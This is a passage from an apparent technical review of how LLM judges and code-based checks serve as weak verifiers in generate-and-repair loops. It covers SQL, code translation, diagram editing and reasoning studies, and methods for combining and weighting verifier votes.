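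The reliable checks did little to find the wrong answers. Of the 58 questions that the basic system got wrong, 55 had queries that ran without an error. One question was about the number of pedestrian crashes in each season in Milwaukee County in 2023, but the query returned twelve monthly counts. The explanation then gave the wrong total and listed February as the month with the fewest crashes, although January had fewer.

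Some wrong queries return a result that looks like a real finding. For example, the contributing-factor fields never contain "N" for "no", so a query that filters for "N" returns nothing, as if no such crashes had happened. The researchers found this mistake in nine draft reference queries for the benchmark by running them.

### The judge on 297 answers

Zhu and colleagues tested three versions of the judge on the 297 answers whose queries had run, of which 242 were correct and 55 wrong.

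| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-acceptance rate | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 of 242 | 33 of 55 | 0.600 | 87.2% |
| With data dictionary | 228 of 242 | 31 of 55 | 0.564 | 88.0% |
| With evidence checklist | 239 of 242 | 51 of 55 | 0.927 | 82.4% |

A precision of 87% is only 5.5 points higher than accepting every answer would have given. The original judge's rejections were even less useful, since 17 of the 39 answers it rejected were correct. When most outputs are already correct, even a low false-rejection rate produces many false alarms.

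The second judge also received the dictionary's definitions of the columns in the query and of similar columns. This is called grounding the judge, and it helps because the column names are misleading. For example, one query counted motorcycle crashes with BIKEFLAG, which marks bicycles, instead of CYCLFLAG, which marks motorcycles.

The evidence checklist was meant to make the judge more careful, but it made the judge accept almost every answer. The judge rejected only seven, three of which were correct. The study did not establish why the checklist had this effect.

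### Repairs and regressions

The researchers then ran the whole loop on all 300 questions and counted how many wrong answers each set of checks repaired and how many correct ones it broke.

| Checks added | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers broken | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 242 (80.7%) |
| Rules on the result's shape | 1 | 0 | 243 (81.0%) |
| Ungrounded judge | 2 | 2 | 242 (80.7%) |
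| Ungrounded judge, rules and voting | 6 | 23 | 225 (75.0%) |
| Grounded judge | 8 | 1 | 249 (83.0%) |
| Grounded judge and fuller feedback | 10 | 1 | 251 (83.7%) |

In the version with voting, the generator wrote up to five queries for each question and the system kept the most common result. This version had the most checks and did worst. It also took almost four times as long as the basic system.

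The main reason is that far more answers started out correct than wrong. The combination repaired about 10% of the 58 wrong answers and broke about 10% of the 242 correct ones. When 81% of answers start out correct, a loop lowers accuracy unless it breaks correct answers at less than a quarter of the rate at which it fixes wrong ones.

Voting probably caused most of the broken answers, since on their own the rules broke none and the ungrounded judge broke two. A vote can replace a correct query with a more common incorrect one before the judge runs. Requiring the judge and every rule to agree also sends more correct results back. Zhu and colleagues did not test voting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

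Grounding the judge improved repair more than error detection. On the 297 answers, the grounded judge caught only two more errors than the original, but in the loop it led to six more repairs. The extra repairs probably came from better feedback, because a judge given the definition of CYCLFLAG can specify which column the generator should use. Two of the eight repairs fixed motorcycle queries that had used the wrong column.

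The fuller feedback added the first rows of the result, the column definitions, a pattern for fixing common mistakes and a list of the queries already tried. The number of repairs rose by two, which is too small a difference to show that the additions helped.

These gains may not hold on new questions. The researchers designed the grounded judge and the fuller feedback after studying failures on the same 300 questions, and tested both with a single 7-billion-parameter model. Neither version repaired any of the questions that compare two groups or periods, which were the hardest category for every model.

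### Scientific programs that run without complaint

In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) used an LLM judge only to audit results after the loop had finished, unlike the crash-data system, where the judge could send work back. Their system translates scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three ways of writing code that runs many calculations at once. They tested it on 30 small programs with three open models, alongside an older system called LASSI.

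The repair prompt depends on how the translation fails. If it doesn't compile, the generator gets the compiler's message. If it crashes, the generator gets a prompt to fix the coordination between parallel calculations. If it prints a word such as "FAIL", the prompt is to fix the numerical logic. A program that runs for too long is rerun with smaller inputs. The loop allows up to nine repairs.

A translation passes if it compiles, exits normally (code 0) and prints no failure word. Shen and colleagues call this an output check, but it doesn't compare the program's numbers with the original's. The failure word has to come from test code inside the program, which the LLM also translated. If the translation leaves out the test, the program can't report a failure.

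The loop accepted 700 of the two systems' 999 translations, and the later LLM check judged 117 of those 700 (17%) to be wrong. The rate was 14% for the new system and 22% for LASSI. The study reports 11.7% because it divides by all 999 translations, including those the loop had already rejected. The 17% figure is more relevant to someone who receives an accepted translation.

| Kind of error | Cases | Example |
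|---|---|---|
| Placeholder instead of the real computation | 31 | The program only filled its output with zeros |
| Numerical error | 28 | Values in an image were off by as much as 255 |
| Self-test skipped | 25 | The program printed "PASS" without comparing anything |
| Wrong parameter | 12 | The code used 0.3 where the test specified 0.001 |
| Indexing or memory error | 9 | The code ignored an image's colour channels |
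| Random numbers set up wrongly | 4 | One starting value per thread instead of one per element |
| Main computation never ran | 2 | The reported running time was not a number |
| Other | 6 | – |

Many of these errors could have been found without an LLM. The loop's check was weak mainly because its rule was so lenient. The researchers had run the original programs to obtain reference outputs, and a simple comparison against these, with some tolerance for rounding, would probably have caught most of the placeholders and large numerical errors.

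### How far to trust the later check

The number 117 itself comes from a weak verifier, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the three generators. The study reports no human review of its verdicts. It showed no obvious sign of favouring its own work, rejecting 24% of the accepted translations by DeepSeek, compared with 15% for GLM-5.2 and 11% for Kimi K2.7 Code. These rates don't show how often its verdicts were right.

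Some of the 117 may be correct programs that printed too little, because the judge was instructed to fail any output it could not verify. The judge may also have missed errors in other programs, which would not be in the count. Its median confidence was 0.95, but it assigned these scores itself, and the study doesn't compare them with known outcomes.

Shen and colleagues also report no false negatives, meaning that the judge accepted none of the translations the loop had rejected. This is weak evidence that the loop rejected no working programs, because the judge had to treat any sign of failure in the output as decisive and was therefore almost certain to reject these translations too.

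The benefit of repair is uncertain for the same reason. For translations from OpenMP to SYCL, the hardest direction, at most 12.5% of first drafts passed with any model. After up to nine repairs, 58–79% did. Both figures are based on the loop's own lenient rule, and the study doesn't show how many translations would have passed the stricter check after each round. Some of the rise may come from programs that merely stopped reporting errors.

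Because the LLM was only an auditor, its mistakes could distort the published success rates but could not cause the loop to damage a working translation. However, the errors the LLM found stayed in the programs.

### Diagrams that only a person can grade

Edits to a diagram usually have no reference output to check against, because several different pictures can satisfy the same request. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* using TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in LaTeX documents. Compiling TikZ code shows only that the syntax is valid, so code that draws the wrong picture can still compile.

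In one example, the code draws a shark and the user wants its teeth removed. The code is a list of shapes and coordinates with no labels for the teeth, so a generator could easily remove the fins instead. When the researchers asked what the code represents, GPT-4's answer was an abstract landscape and Gemini 3's was a seagull.

The experiment tested 20 generator-verifier pairs on 100 edits, with three runs of each edit. The generators were Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Most verifiers used one of these two models to check the code, the picture or both, and returned a score and written feedback. The loop stopped when the verifier gave a perfect score, or after five rounds. No other check could overrule the verifier, so a single false acceptance ended work on that edit.

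Eight people rated the pictures from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as correct. The raters agreed closely when more than one of them rated the same picture, but most pictures had only one rating.

| Verifier | Generator | Precision of acceptance | Perfect pictures accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, with code and pictures | Gemini | 71% | 95% | 0.815 |
| Gemini, with pictures only | Gemini | 76% | 82% | 0.791 |
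| Gemini, with code and pictures | Qwen | 69% | 86% | 0.765 |
| Qwen, with code only | Qwen | 30% | 95% | 0.458 |
| Accept everything | Gemini | 60% | 100% | 0.751 |

The best F1 score, 0.815 out of 1, is less impressive than it looks, because accepting every picture scores 0.751. That figure is in the last row, for a verifier that located objects in the picture. Its scores were so uninformative that its best passing score was zero, which accepts every picture. The researchers also chose each passing score after seeing the human ratings, so all the results are slightly optimistic.

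The verifiers were strongly biased towards acceptance. Even the best one was wrong on 29% of the pictures it accepted, although some of these were near misses that people had rated 4.

More elaborate verifiers did no better than simple ones. One listed the properties the new picture should have and checked each separately, and its F1 was 0.775 at best. Another wrote Python code to examine the picture more closely and reached 0.814, the same as asking the model directly. These results and the checklist in the crash-data study suggest that a more detailed procedure doesn't by itself make a judge more accurate.

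The verifiers' scores also matched human ratings much less closely for Gemini's pictures than for Qwen's. This fits Iyengar's finding that a strong model's errors are harder for unit tests to catch.

### Feedback for weak generators, accurate stopping for strong ones

Qwen started with 20–24 perfect edits out of 100 and finished with 33–36 after feedback from Gemini. With a placebo verifier, which always returned the same sentence saying that the edit had not been applied and asking the generator to apply it, Qwen reached about 28–30. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from trying again, without any information about the picture.

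Gemini started with about 75 perfect edits and gained little from feedback. When it judged its own pictures, its largest gain was two. The placebo sentence made its results worse because it gave the generator feedback that correct edits were wrong.

The best result for Gemini, 85 perfect edits, came from a verifier that gave no written feedback. It measured how similar the new picture was to pictures that people had already rated perfect, so the loop stopped when it reached a known good answer. A real system would not have these pictures, so the result indicates how much Gemini could gain from better stopping decisions but does not offer a practical method.

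The results differ because Gemini started with about 75 correct edits that could be lost, and Qwen with only about 20. Like Gemini, the crash-data system had many correct first attempts (81%). However, Reux and colleagues tested only two generators, and newer models may behave differently.

### What makes feedback useful

The researchers also read 138 randomly chosen cases, each with a picture, the feedback on it and the next picture. In the cases that ended in a perfect edit, the feedback did most or all of the following: say exactly what was wrong, explain what to change, cover every problem and keep to the original instruction.

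Suppose the user asked for the shark's teeth to go, and the generator removed the fins instead. These invented messages show the difference.

| Feedback | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "The shark doesn't look right." | Too vague to act on |
| "The teeth are still there." | True, but omits the missing fins and gives no guidance |
| "The waves should be darker." | Has nothing to do with the instruction |
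| "The teeth remain and the fins are gone. Restore the fins and delete the white triangles in the mouth." | Precise, complete and easy to follow |

A verifier needs to check both that an edit makes the requested change and that it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The last message also covers this requirement, which is easy to overlook.

Good feedback did not always improve the picture. Most rounds left its quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen failed to apply the feedback. It sometimes ignored the feedback and sometimes made changes with no visible effect on the drawing, such as adding comments to the code.

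This part of the study describes what successful feedback had in common but did not vary one quality at a time. Ray and Goyal's text-adventure experiment is stronger evidence that guidance matters because it changed only the message.

### Replacing code with an LLM in a repair loop

Unlike these three studies, *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) gives the same job to both ordinary code and an LLM, in a loop that repairs step-by-step reasoning. An LLM first translates the reasoning into a structured form. Code then recalculates the arithmetic and tests any conditions it can evaluate, while an LLM judges whether the other steps follow. If either check fails, the reasoning goes back for repair, for up to five rounds.

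The researchers then replaced the calculations and condition tests with LLM judgements. The number of competition mathematics problems solved fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. On tasks that involve steering a robot around a grid, success fell from 91% to 84% on medium-sized grids and from 82% to 77% on large ones, but rose from 98% to 99% on small ones. On questions about family relationships, which require little calculation, the score fell only from 69.4% to 67.9%. The differences are small, but on tasks that require calculation, most of them favour code.

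The verifier used code to check some steps, but an LLM still translated every solution and judged the steps that code could not check. The verifier as a whole was not strong. On a separate set of school-level mathematics solutions, it accepted 9.7% of the wrong ones and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones.

### Code and LLM judges on the same stages

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) examines how LLMs explain security flaws in C and C++ programs. An LLM can correctly report that a program uses memory after releasing it, but blame the wrong line. In the study's main example, an outdated comment suggests that a function releases an object, but the function only removes the object from an index. Both the model and an LLM judge treat the comment as accurate. A developer who relied on the explanation might fix the wrong part of the program.

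Their system, VERA, makes the model fill in a structured record with the variables involved, each change of state (such as from "allocated" to "freed"), the path through the program and the final verdict. Eight stages then check the record. Five use only code, one uses code with some help from an LLM, and two rely mainly on an LLM. VERA marks the record as seriously flawed if any stage finds a definite error, but only gives a warning for something that the available code can't confirm. It audits explanations and doesn't repair them, though a repair loop could use its reports.

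Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict. They compared VERA with a version that used an LLM at all eight stages. The table gives the results for flaws in which a program uses memory after releasing it. The first figure in each cell is the share of inserted errors that the stage caught, and the second is how often it raised an alarm when the inserted error belonged to a different stage.

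| What the stage checks | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and operations are complete and real | 53% / 0% | 62% / 13% | 69% / 30% | 98% / 1% |
| Every path mentioned exists in the record | 100% / 0% | 68% / 0% | 44% / 14% | 100% / 10% |
| No evidence comes from code that can't run | 91% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 22% / 1% | 100% / 22% |
| No step is missing | 59% / 0% | 16% / 2% | 73% / 35% | 100% / 0% |
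| Changes of state are correct and in order | 100% / 1% | 0% / 9% | 62% / 26% | 100% / 0% |
| The verdict agrees with the reasoning | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 9% | 100% / 19% |

VERA almost never raised a false alarm at these stages, so its rejections were reliable. Its acceptances were less reliable because it missed 47% of the errors in the list of variables and operations and 41% of the missing steps. It checks only operations that it can identify with certainty in the code, which keeps false alarms low but lets errors through.

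The LLM judges differed more from one another than from VERA. GPT-4.1 missed most errors at several stages, and DeepSeek-V3 raised many false alarms. Mistral Large caught nearly all errors but had false alarm rates of 10–22% at three stages. It clearly beat VERA at finding missing steps and at checking variables and operations. Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or outperforms the LLM version at every stage that uses code, but their results for Mistral contradict this. They also state that VERA caught 91.5% of missing steps, but their detailed results show 59–71%, depending on the type of flaw.

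The two remaining stages look for unsupported assumptions and for different names that refer to the same memory. VERA uses an LLM in these stages too, and neither version was reliably better. Both versions caught only 17–50% of the errors about shared memory among the flaws in the table.

The inserted errors may give code checks an advantage, because some were references to a path that the record never declares, which a simple lookup will always find. In response, Hu and colleagues asked LLMs to list the errors in 3,000 unaltered records and found that nearly all the listed errors fitted the same eight categories. This supports the choice of categories, but it doesn't show that natural errors are as easy to detect as inserted ones.

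The study's best-known figure, that LLM judges miss 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA finds, is harder to interpret. It is calculated as if every error VERA reported were real. In addition, the LLM judges assessed free-form explanations while VERA assessed structured records, so an error in a record may not have been in the corresponding explanation.

VERA's reports are also a poor guide to whether the model's verdict on the program is right. The stage that compares the verdict with the reasoning found an error in 64% of records with a correct verdict and 59% of those with an incorrect one. For the other stages, the gap was at most three percentage points. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that models are often right for the wrong reasons. Discarding the flagged records would therefore not make the remaining verdicts more accurate. The reports are more useful to a developer who already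 has a verdict and needs to know whether the explanation points to the right line.

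## Combining several weak verifiers

Many tasks have no strong verifier, but a designer can usually find several weak ones. An output that passes all of them is much more likely to be correct than one that passes a single check, provided the verifiers make different mistakes. When they make the same mistakes, the extra checks add work without making the result more reliable.

In the earlier example, a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones accepts 27 correct outputs and 14 wrong ones, a precision of 66%. Suppose an output must also pass a second judge with the same error rates. If the two judges err independently, the second passes about 24 of the 27 correct outputs and 3 of the 14 wrong ones, and precision rises to about 90%. If the second judge repeats every mistake of the first, it passes all 41 outputs and precision stays at 66%. If it passes about 24 of the correct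 outputs and half of the wrong ones, precision is 78%.

The relevant figure is therefore how often the second judge accepts wrong outputs that the first judge has already accepted, not its overall false-acceptance rate. Measuring this requires a labelled sample on which both judges have voted.

The rule for combining votes also makes a difference. The table assumes independent judges, all with the same error rates.

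| Rule for accepting | Correct outputs accepted, of 30 | Wrong outputs accepted, of 70 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 27.0 | 14.0 | 66% |
| Two of two accept | 24.3 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Three of three accept | 21.9 | 0.6 | 98% |
| At least two of three accept | 29.2 | 7.3 | 80% |

Accepting an output only when every judge approves it gives the highest precision, but more correct outputs are rejected with each judge added. A majority vote keeps nearly all the correct outputs but lets more wrong ones through.

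### How many votes a panel is worth

Real judges fall between independence and copying. Statisticians summarise this with an effective number of votes. If *n* judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The panel counts as *n* independent votes when ρ = 0 and as one vote when ρ = 1. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges of the same kind helps only up to that limit.

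*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 judge configurations. By the formula, they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above 2.8. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so judges from the same family were largely redundant, and a new prompt for the same model adds little compared with a new model family. The panel still did better than any of its members.

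Studies of other panels found similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so a system that treated unanimous approval as proof would have been wrong on those items too. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

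### How Weaver weights the votes

Counting votes equally also assumes that the verifiers are equally good. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tested 33 LLM judges and reward models and found that their success at picking correct answers differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. Weights fitted with the correct labels for every answer beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. But few users have those labels, and the fitted weights did much worse with labels for only 1% of the data.

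Their method, Weaver, works with about that many labels. It draws on weak supervision, a family of statistical techniques for labelling data using many unreliable sources.

1. **Turn scores into votes.** LLM judges answer yes or no, but reward models give scores on different scales. Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and counts a score above a threshold as a vote to accept. Labels for about 1% of the questions, or 5 to 10 per dataset, set the thresholds and give an estimate of how many answers are correct.
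2. **Drop poor verifiers.** A verifier that accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing carries little information. If 20–80% of the answers are correct, Weaver drops every verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range. When correct answers are rarer, it drops only the verifiers that accept more than 80%, and when they are more common, only those that accept less than 20%.
3. **Estimate each verifier's accuracy** from how often it agrees with the others.
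4. **Weight the votes** by the estimated accuracies, and return the answer most likely to be correct.

The third step is the surprising one, because it needs no further labels. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *t*₁ and *t*₂ the chances that two verifiers accept a correct answer, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the chances that they accept a wrong one. Then

share accepted by the first = *pt*₁ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁

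share accepted by both = *pt*₁*t*₂ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁*f*₂.

Counting votes gives the left-hand sides. Three verifiers give three equations of each kind, which is enough to solve for their six unknown rates. With more verifiers, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so Weaver searches for the rates that fit them best.

The two independent judges in the example show why this works. Each accepts 41% of outputs. If their votes were unrelated, both would accept the same output 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41), but they do so 27% of the time. The method attributes this extra agreement to correctness. The equations alone can't always rule out that the verifiers are systematically more likely to accept wrong answers than right ones, so the method also needs most of them to be better than chance. This is another reason to drop the poor ones first. In one test, dropping verifiers raised Weaver's average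 success from 79.4% to 85.2%.

The weights in the fourth step come from Bayes' rule. A vote to accept multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, and a vote to reject multiplies them by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). For the judge in the example, these factors are 4.5 and 1/8. For a poor judge that accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, a vote to accept multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If five such judges accept an answer and the judge from the example rejects it, the answer wins a majority vote five to one, but the weighted vote gives it about a 12% chance of being correct.

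### What breaks when errors are shared

All of this depends on one assumption, conditional independence. Once you know whether an answer is correct, one verifier's vote must not help you predict another's.

When verifiers share errors, multiplying the factors counts the same evidence several times, which makes the result overconfident. Shared errors also distort the accuracy estimates, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the second judge in the example copies the first, so both accept the same 41% of outputs. If 30% of outputs are correct, two judges that each accept 41%, including every correct output, would both accept only 32% if their errors were independent. The method would therefore greatly overestimate the accuracy of the copying pair and give the most weight to two votes that should count as one.

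Saad-Falcon and colleagues offer the low average correlation between their verifiers' scores, only about 0.03, as a sign of diversity, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The votes of the two independent judges in the example would correlate at about 0.43 because both usually accept correct outputs. An average near zero suggests that many of the 33 verifiers hardly track correctness, and it leaves open whether the good ones share their errors. The researchers themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of additional verifiers to shared biases on hard questions.

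### Weaver's results

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question and Weaver picked one. The questions came from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and two sets of exam questions drawn from MMLU. Majority voting returns the most common final answer without using a verifier.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
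| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Best possible selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

The last row shows coverage, the success rate a perfect verifier would reach. Weaver closed almost four fifths of the gap between majority voting and that limit. It also scored slightly higher than single answers from o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time, which averaged 86.7%.

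Weaver did less well with smaller models. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no verifier had more than 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, which closed about a third of the gap between majority voting (57.2%) and the best possible selection (97.4%). Part of that 97.4% reflects lucky guesses, because GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests and a hundred attempts will often include the right letter by chance. At least one of the small model's attempts was right on 95.2% of GPQA questions, compared with 81.0% for the large model, although the small model's first answers were right much less often.

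Weaver's gain may come partly from combining verifiers and partly from knowing which one to trust. On MATH-500, the single best reward model, chosen using the answer key, scored 94.4%, slightly more than Weaver. On GPQA, the best one scored only 58.4%, so combining seems to have contributed much more there.

Combining different LLM judges worked better than asking one judge with several prompts. The best judge selected a correct GPQA answer 61.1% of the time with one prompt and 57.2% of the time with five differently worded prompts. The five best judges together selected a correct answer 65.2% of the time.

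Running dozens of large models to check every answer takes a lot of compute. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined score, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy. The later method *FUSE* (2026) is designed to combine verifiers without labelled data.

### When more votes lower precision

In October 2026, Iyengar published a reanalysis of the votes that Saad-Falcon and colleagues had released, using eight of the LLM judges. Each call went to one of the eight at random, and Iyengar compared a single call with the majority vote of nine calls.

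On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single call accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time, so if the judges had erred independently, only about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by that many. Going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The eight extra calls per answer changed the share of questions answered correctly by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

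On GPQA, the same change reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and increased acceptance of correct answers by 7%. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 sampled answers, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

Precision depends on the verifier only through the ratio of false acceptances to true ones, and this gives an exact condition. Let *T*₁ and *F*₁ be the chances that one call accepts a correct and a wrong answer, and *T*ₖ and *F*ₖ the same chances for a majority of *k* calls. More votes lower precision when

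*F*ₖ/*F*₁ > *T*ₖ/*T*₁,

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. On MATH-500 the factors were 1.052 and 1.026, so the condition held by a small margin. These are averages, and individual questions varied. Nine calls lowered the precision that unlimited sampling would reach on 61% of MATH-500 questions, and raised it on 86% of GPQA questions.

A majority vote reinforces the verdict that most judges would give on an answer. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three quarters of the judges, and the other 40% by almost none. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, and a very large panel accepts 60%. Suppose that 90% of correct answers are accepted by every judge and the rest by none. Voting then doesn't change how many correct answers are accepted, and if 40% of all answers are correct, precision falls from 56% to 50%.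 But if every correct answer is accepted by 60% of the judges, a large panel accepts all of them instead of 60%. Precision then rises from 46% to 53%, even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers.

A requirement that all judges agree can't let in more wrong answers in this way, though it will reject more correct ones.

Even where votes help, they use compute that could generate more answers instead. Iyengar counted each judge call as equal to one new answer and compared fixed policies with the mix of calls and answers that turned out best. On GPQA, always using nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best mix, and always using one scored 2.6 points below. A small labelled trial predicted the right mix almost perfectly if it kept the judges' error rates separate for each question. Pooled rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 samples, but the actual gain was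 4.8, because the judges' error rates vary with the difficulty of the question.

Iyengar also tested Weaver's combined score from the same release. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest score gave 86–93% correct, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% when the judges selected the answer. On GPQA, it gave only about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call.

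That figure is hard to reconcile with the 72.1% that Saad-Falcon and colleagues report for GPQA Diamond. It is close to the 42.9% they report for the generator's first answer, so choosing answers by the score in Iyengar's analysis was apparently no better than picking at random. Iyengar does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from differences in the questions or in the version of the score. Until it is explained, the MATH-500 result is the safer evidence for Weaver, and anyone who wants to use a combined score on a new task should test it there first.

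### Fifty small programs instead of four judges

Weaver can combine any verifiers that vote, including programs. The spatial-layout system by Zhang and colleagues, which checks room plans and posters against a description, uses Weaver to combine checks that an LLM wrote. One of its 26 tasks is a music practice room with a piano in one corner and a semicircle of chairs and music stands for a string quartet.

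The system first generates 100 layouts for the task. The user labels about ten of them as right or wrong and can add notes, such as "the piano isn't in the corner". GPT-5.4 then writes 50 checking programs. It plans each one in words before writing the code, and samples with high randomness so that the programs differ. The programs use a small set of ready-made spatial queries, such as whether one object faces another, how far apart two objects are, or whether they overlap. Each program accepts the layout, rejects it or abstains.

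Weaver failed here when it used only its usual rule for dropping verifiers, so Zhang and colleagues also tested every program on the labelled layouts and kept those that did reasonably well overall or whose acceptances or rejections were mostly right. Weaver then weighted the remaining programs by their votes on all 100 layouts. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, because one model wrote all the programs and the researchers observe that the programs tend to overlap in what they check.

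For comparison, four LLMs judged the layouts directly, from a list of objects and coordinates or from a picture. The table gives average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Verifier | Rooms, Weaver | Rooms, best method | Posters, Weaver | Posters, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LLM judges, from coordinates | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| LLM judges, from pictures | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

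The "best method" is whichever of four ways of combining votes worked best for that verifier. The headline claim of a sevenfold improvement comes from logistic regression, one of the four, which worked especially badly for the judges. When each side used its best method, the programs' score was 1.7 times the judges' for rooms and 1.3 times for posters. The comparison also favoured the programs because three of the four judges were small open models, and because GPT-5.4 was given the user's labels and notes when it wrote the programs, while Zhang and colleagues list only the task description and the layout as the judges' input.

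Code probably still has a real advantage, because it measures distances and angles exactly. In one task, a dining room for more than four people could have chairs only along the table's two long sides. The judges often accepted rooms that broke this rule.

Weighting the programs' votes with Weaver instead of counting them equally raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.84 for rooms and from 0.62 to 0.79 for posters, because fewer correct layouts were rejected. For a book cover titled "The Modern Home", so many programs rejected correct layouts that an equal vote accepted only 3% of them, while Weaver accepted 94%. But the layouts accepted by an equal vote were more often correct, at 94% for posters and 84% for rooms, compared with 85% and 81% for Weaver. An equal vote might therefore be better for a loop that can easily generate more layouts and in which a wrong one would do harm.

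### Using the combined verdict to guide repair

Zhang and colleagues then put the Weaver-weighted verifier into a repair loop with up to ten rounds. They compared binary feedback, which gave the generator its failed layout and the verdict, with worded feedback, which added an explanation from every program that had rejected the layout. GPT-5.4 had written these explanations in advance, one for each way a program could reject a layout, and the system listed them in order of the programs' estimated reliability.

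A person checked 25 final layouts for each of five room tasks.

| Verifier and feedback | Layouts a person approved | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 23.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 judging a picture, worded | 40.8% | 2.9 |
| Combined programs, binary | 65.6% | 6.4 |
| Combined programs, worded | 89.6% | 2.2 |

The paper describes the last result as an improvement of 66.2%, but this is the difference in percentage points. The approval rate almost quadrupled.

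The comparison with the GPT-5.4 judge shows the harm that false acceptances do. For the string quartet, the loop with this judge produced acceptable rooms 12% of the time, slightly below the generator's 14% on its own, because the judge accepted many rooms that the person then rejected. With the combined programs, the loop produced acceptable rooms 64% of the time with binary feedback and 100% of the time with worded feedback.

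Both kinds of feedback were used with the same verifier, so the 24-point difference between them is due to the messages. Better drafts make the loop less likely to run out of rounds. They also increase the share of accepted layouts that are correct, because precision depends on the generator as well as the verifier.

Binary feedback did better than worded feedback on the hotel lobby task, where the person approved all 25 layouts made with binary feedback and 84% of those made with worded feedback. The binary loop averaged the full ten rounds on that task, so the verifier was probably rejecting lobbies that a person would have accepted. The study didn't test discarding the failed layout and starting afresh, so it doesn't show whether binary feedback was better than resampling with the same verifier.

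## Deciding when a weak verdict is enough

A strong check often exists but takes too much work to run on every output. For example, a mathematician can read a proof line by line but can't read a thousand proofs a day that way. A loop can act on the weak verdict in clear cases and save the strong check for doubtful ones. Kiyani and colleagues worked out which cases count as doubtful and built an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification (SSV), that decides for each output in turn whether to use the strong check.

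### Two thresholds from three costs

Suppose a weak verifier gives each output a score *w*, and *w* is the probability that the output is correct. The system can accept the output, reject it, or call the strong verifier and follow its verdict. Let a strong check cost 1, a wrong acceptance *a* and a wrong rejection *b*. The expected costs are then

accept: *a*(1 − *w*)

reject: *bw*

strong check: 1.

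The system should accept when *w* is above 1 − 1/*a*, because the expected loss from accepting, *a*(1 − *w*), is then less than 1, the loss from running the strong check. It should reject when *w* is below 1/*b*, because the expected loss from rejecting, *bw*, is then less than 1. Between these thresholds, running the strong check has the lowest expected loss.

If either mistake costs as much as ten strong checks, the system accepts above 0.9, rejects below 0.1 and checks the rest.

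| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of a strong check | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 1 | Accept |
| 0.80 | 2 | 8 | 1 | Check |
| 0.50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Check |
| 0.04 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |

An output with a score of 0.8 is probably correct, but it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. If a mistake means a loss of 10 units, accepting the output carries an expected loss of 2, so a strong check that uses 1 unit and prevents the mistake is worth running.

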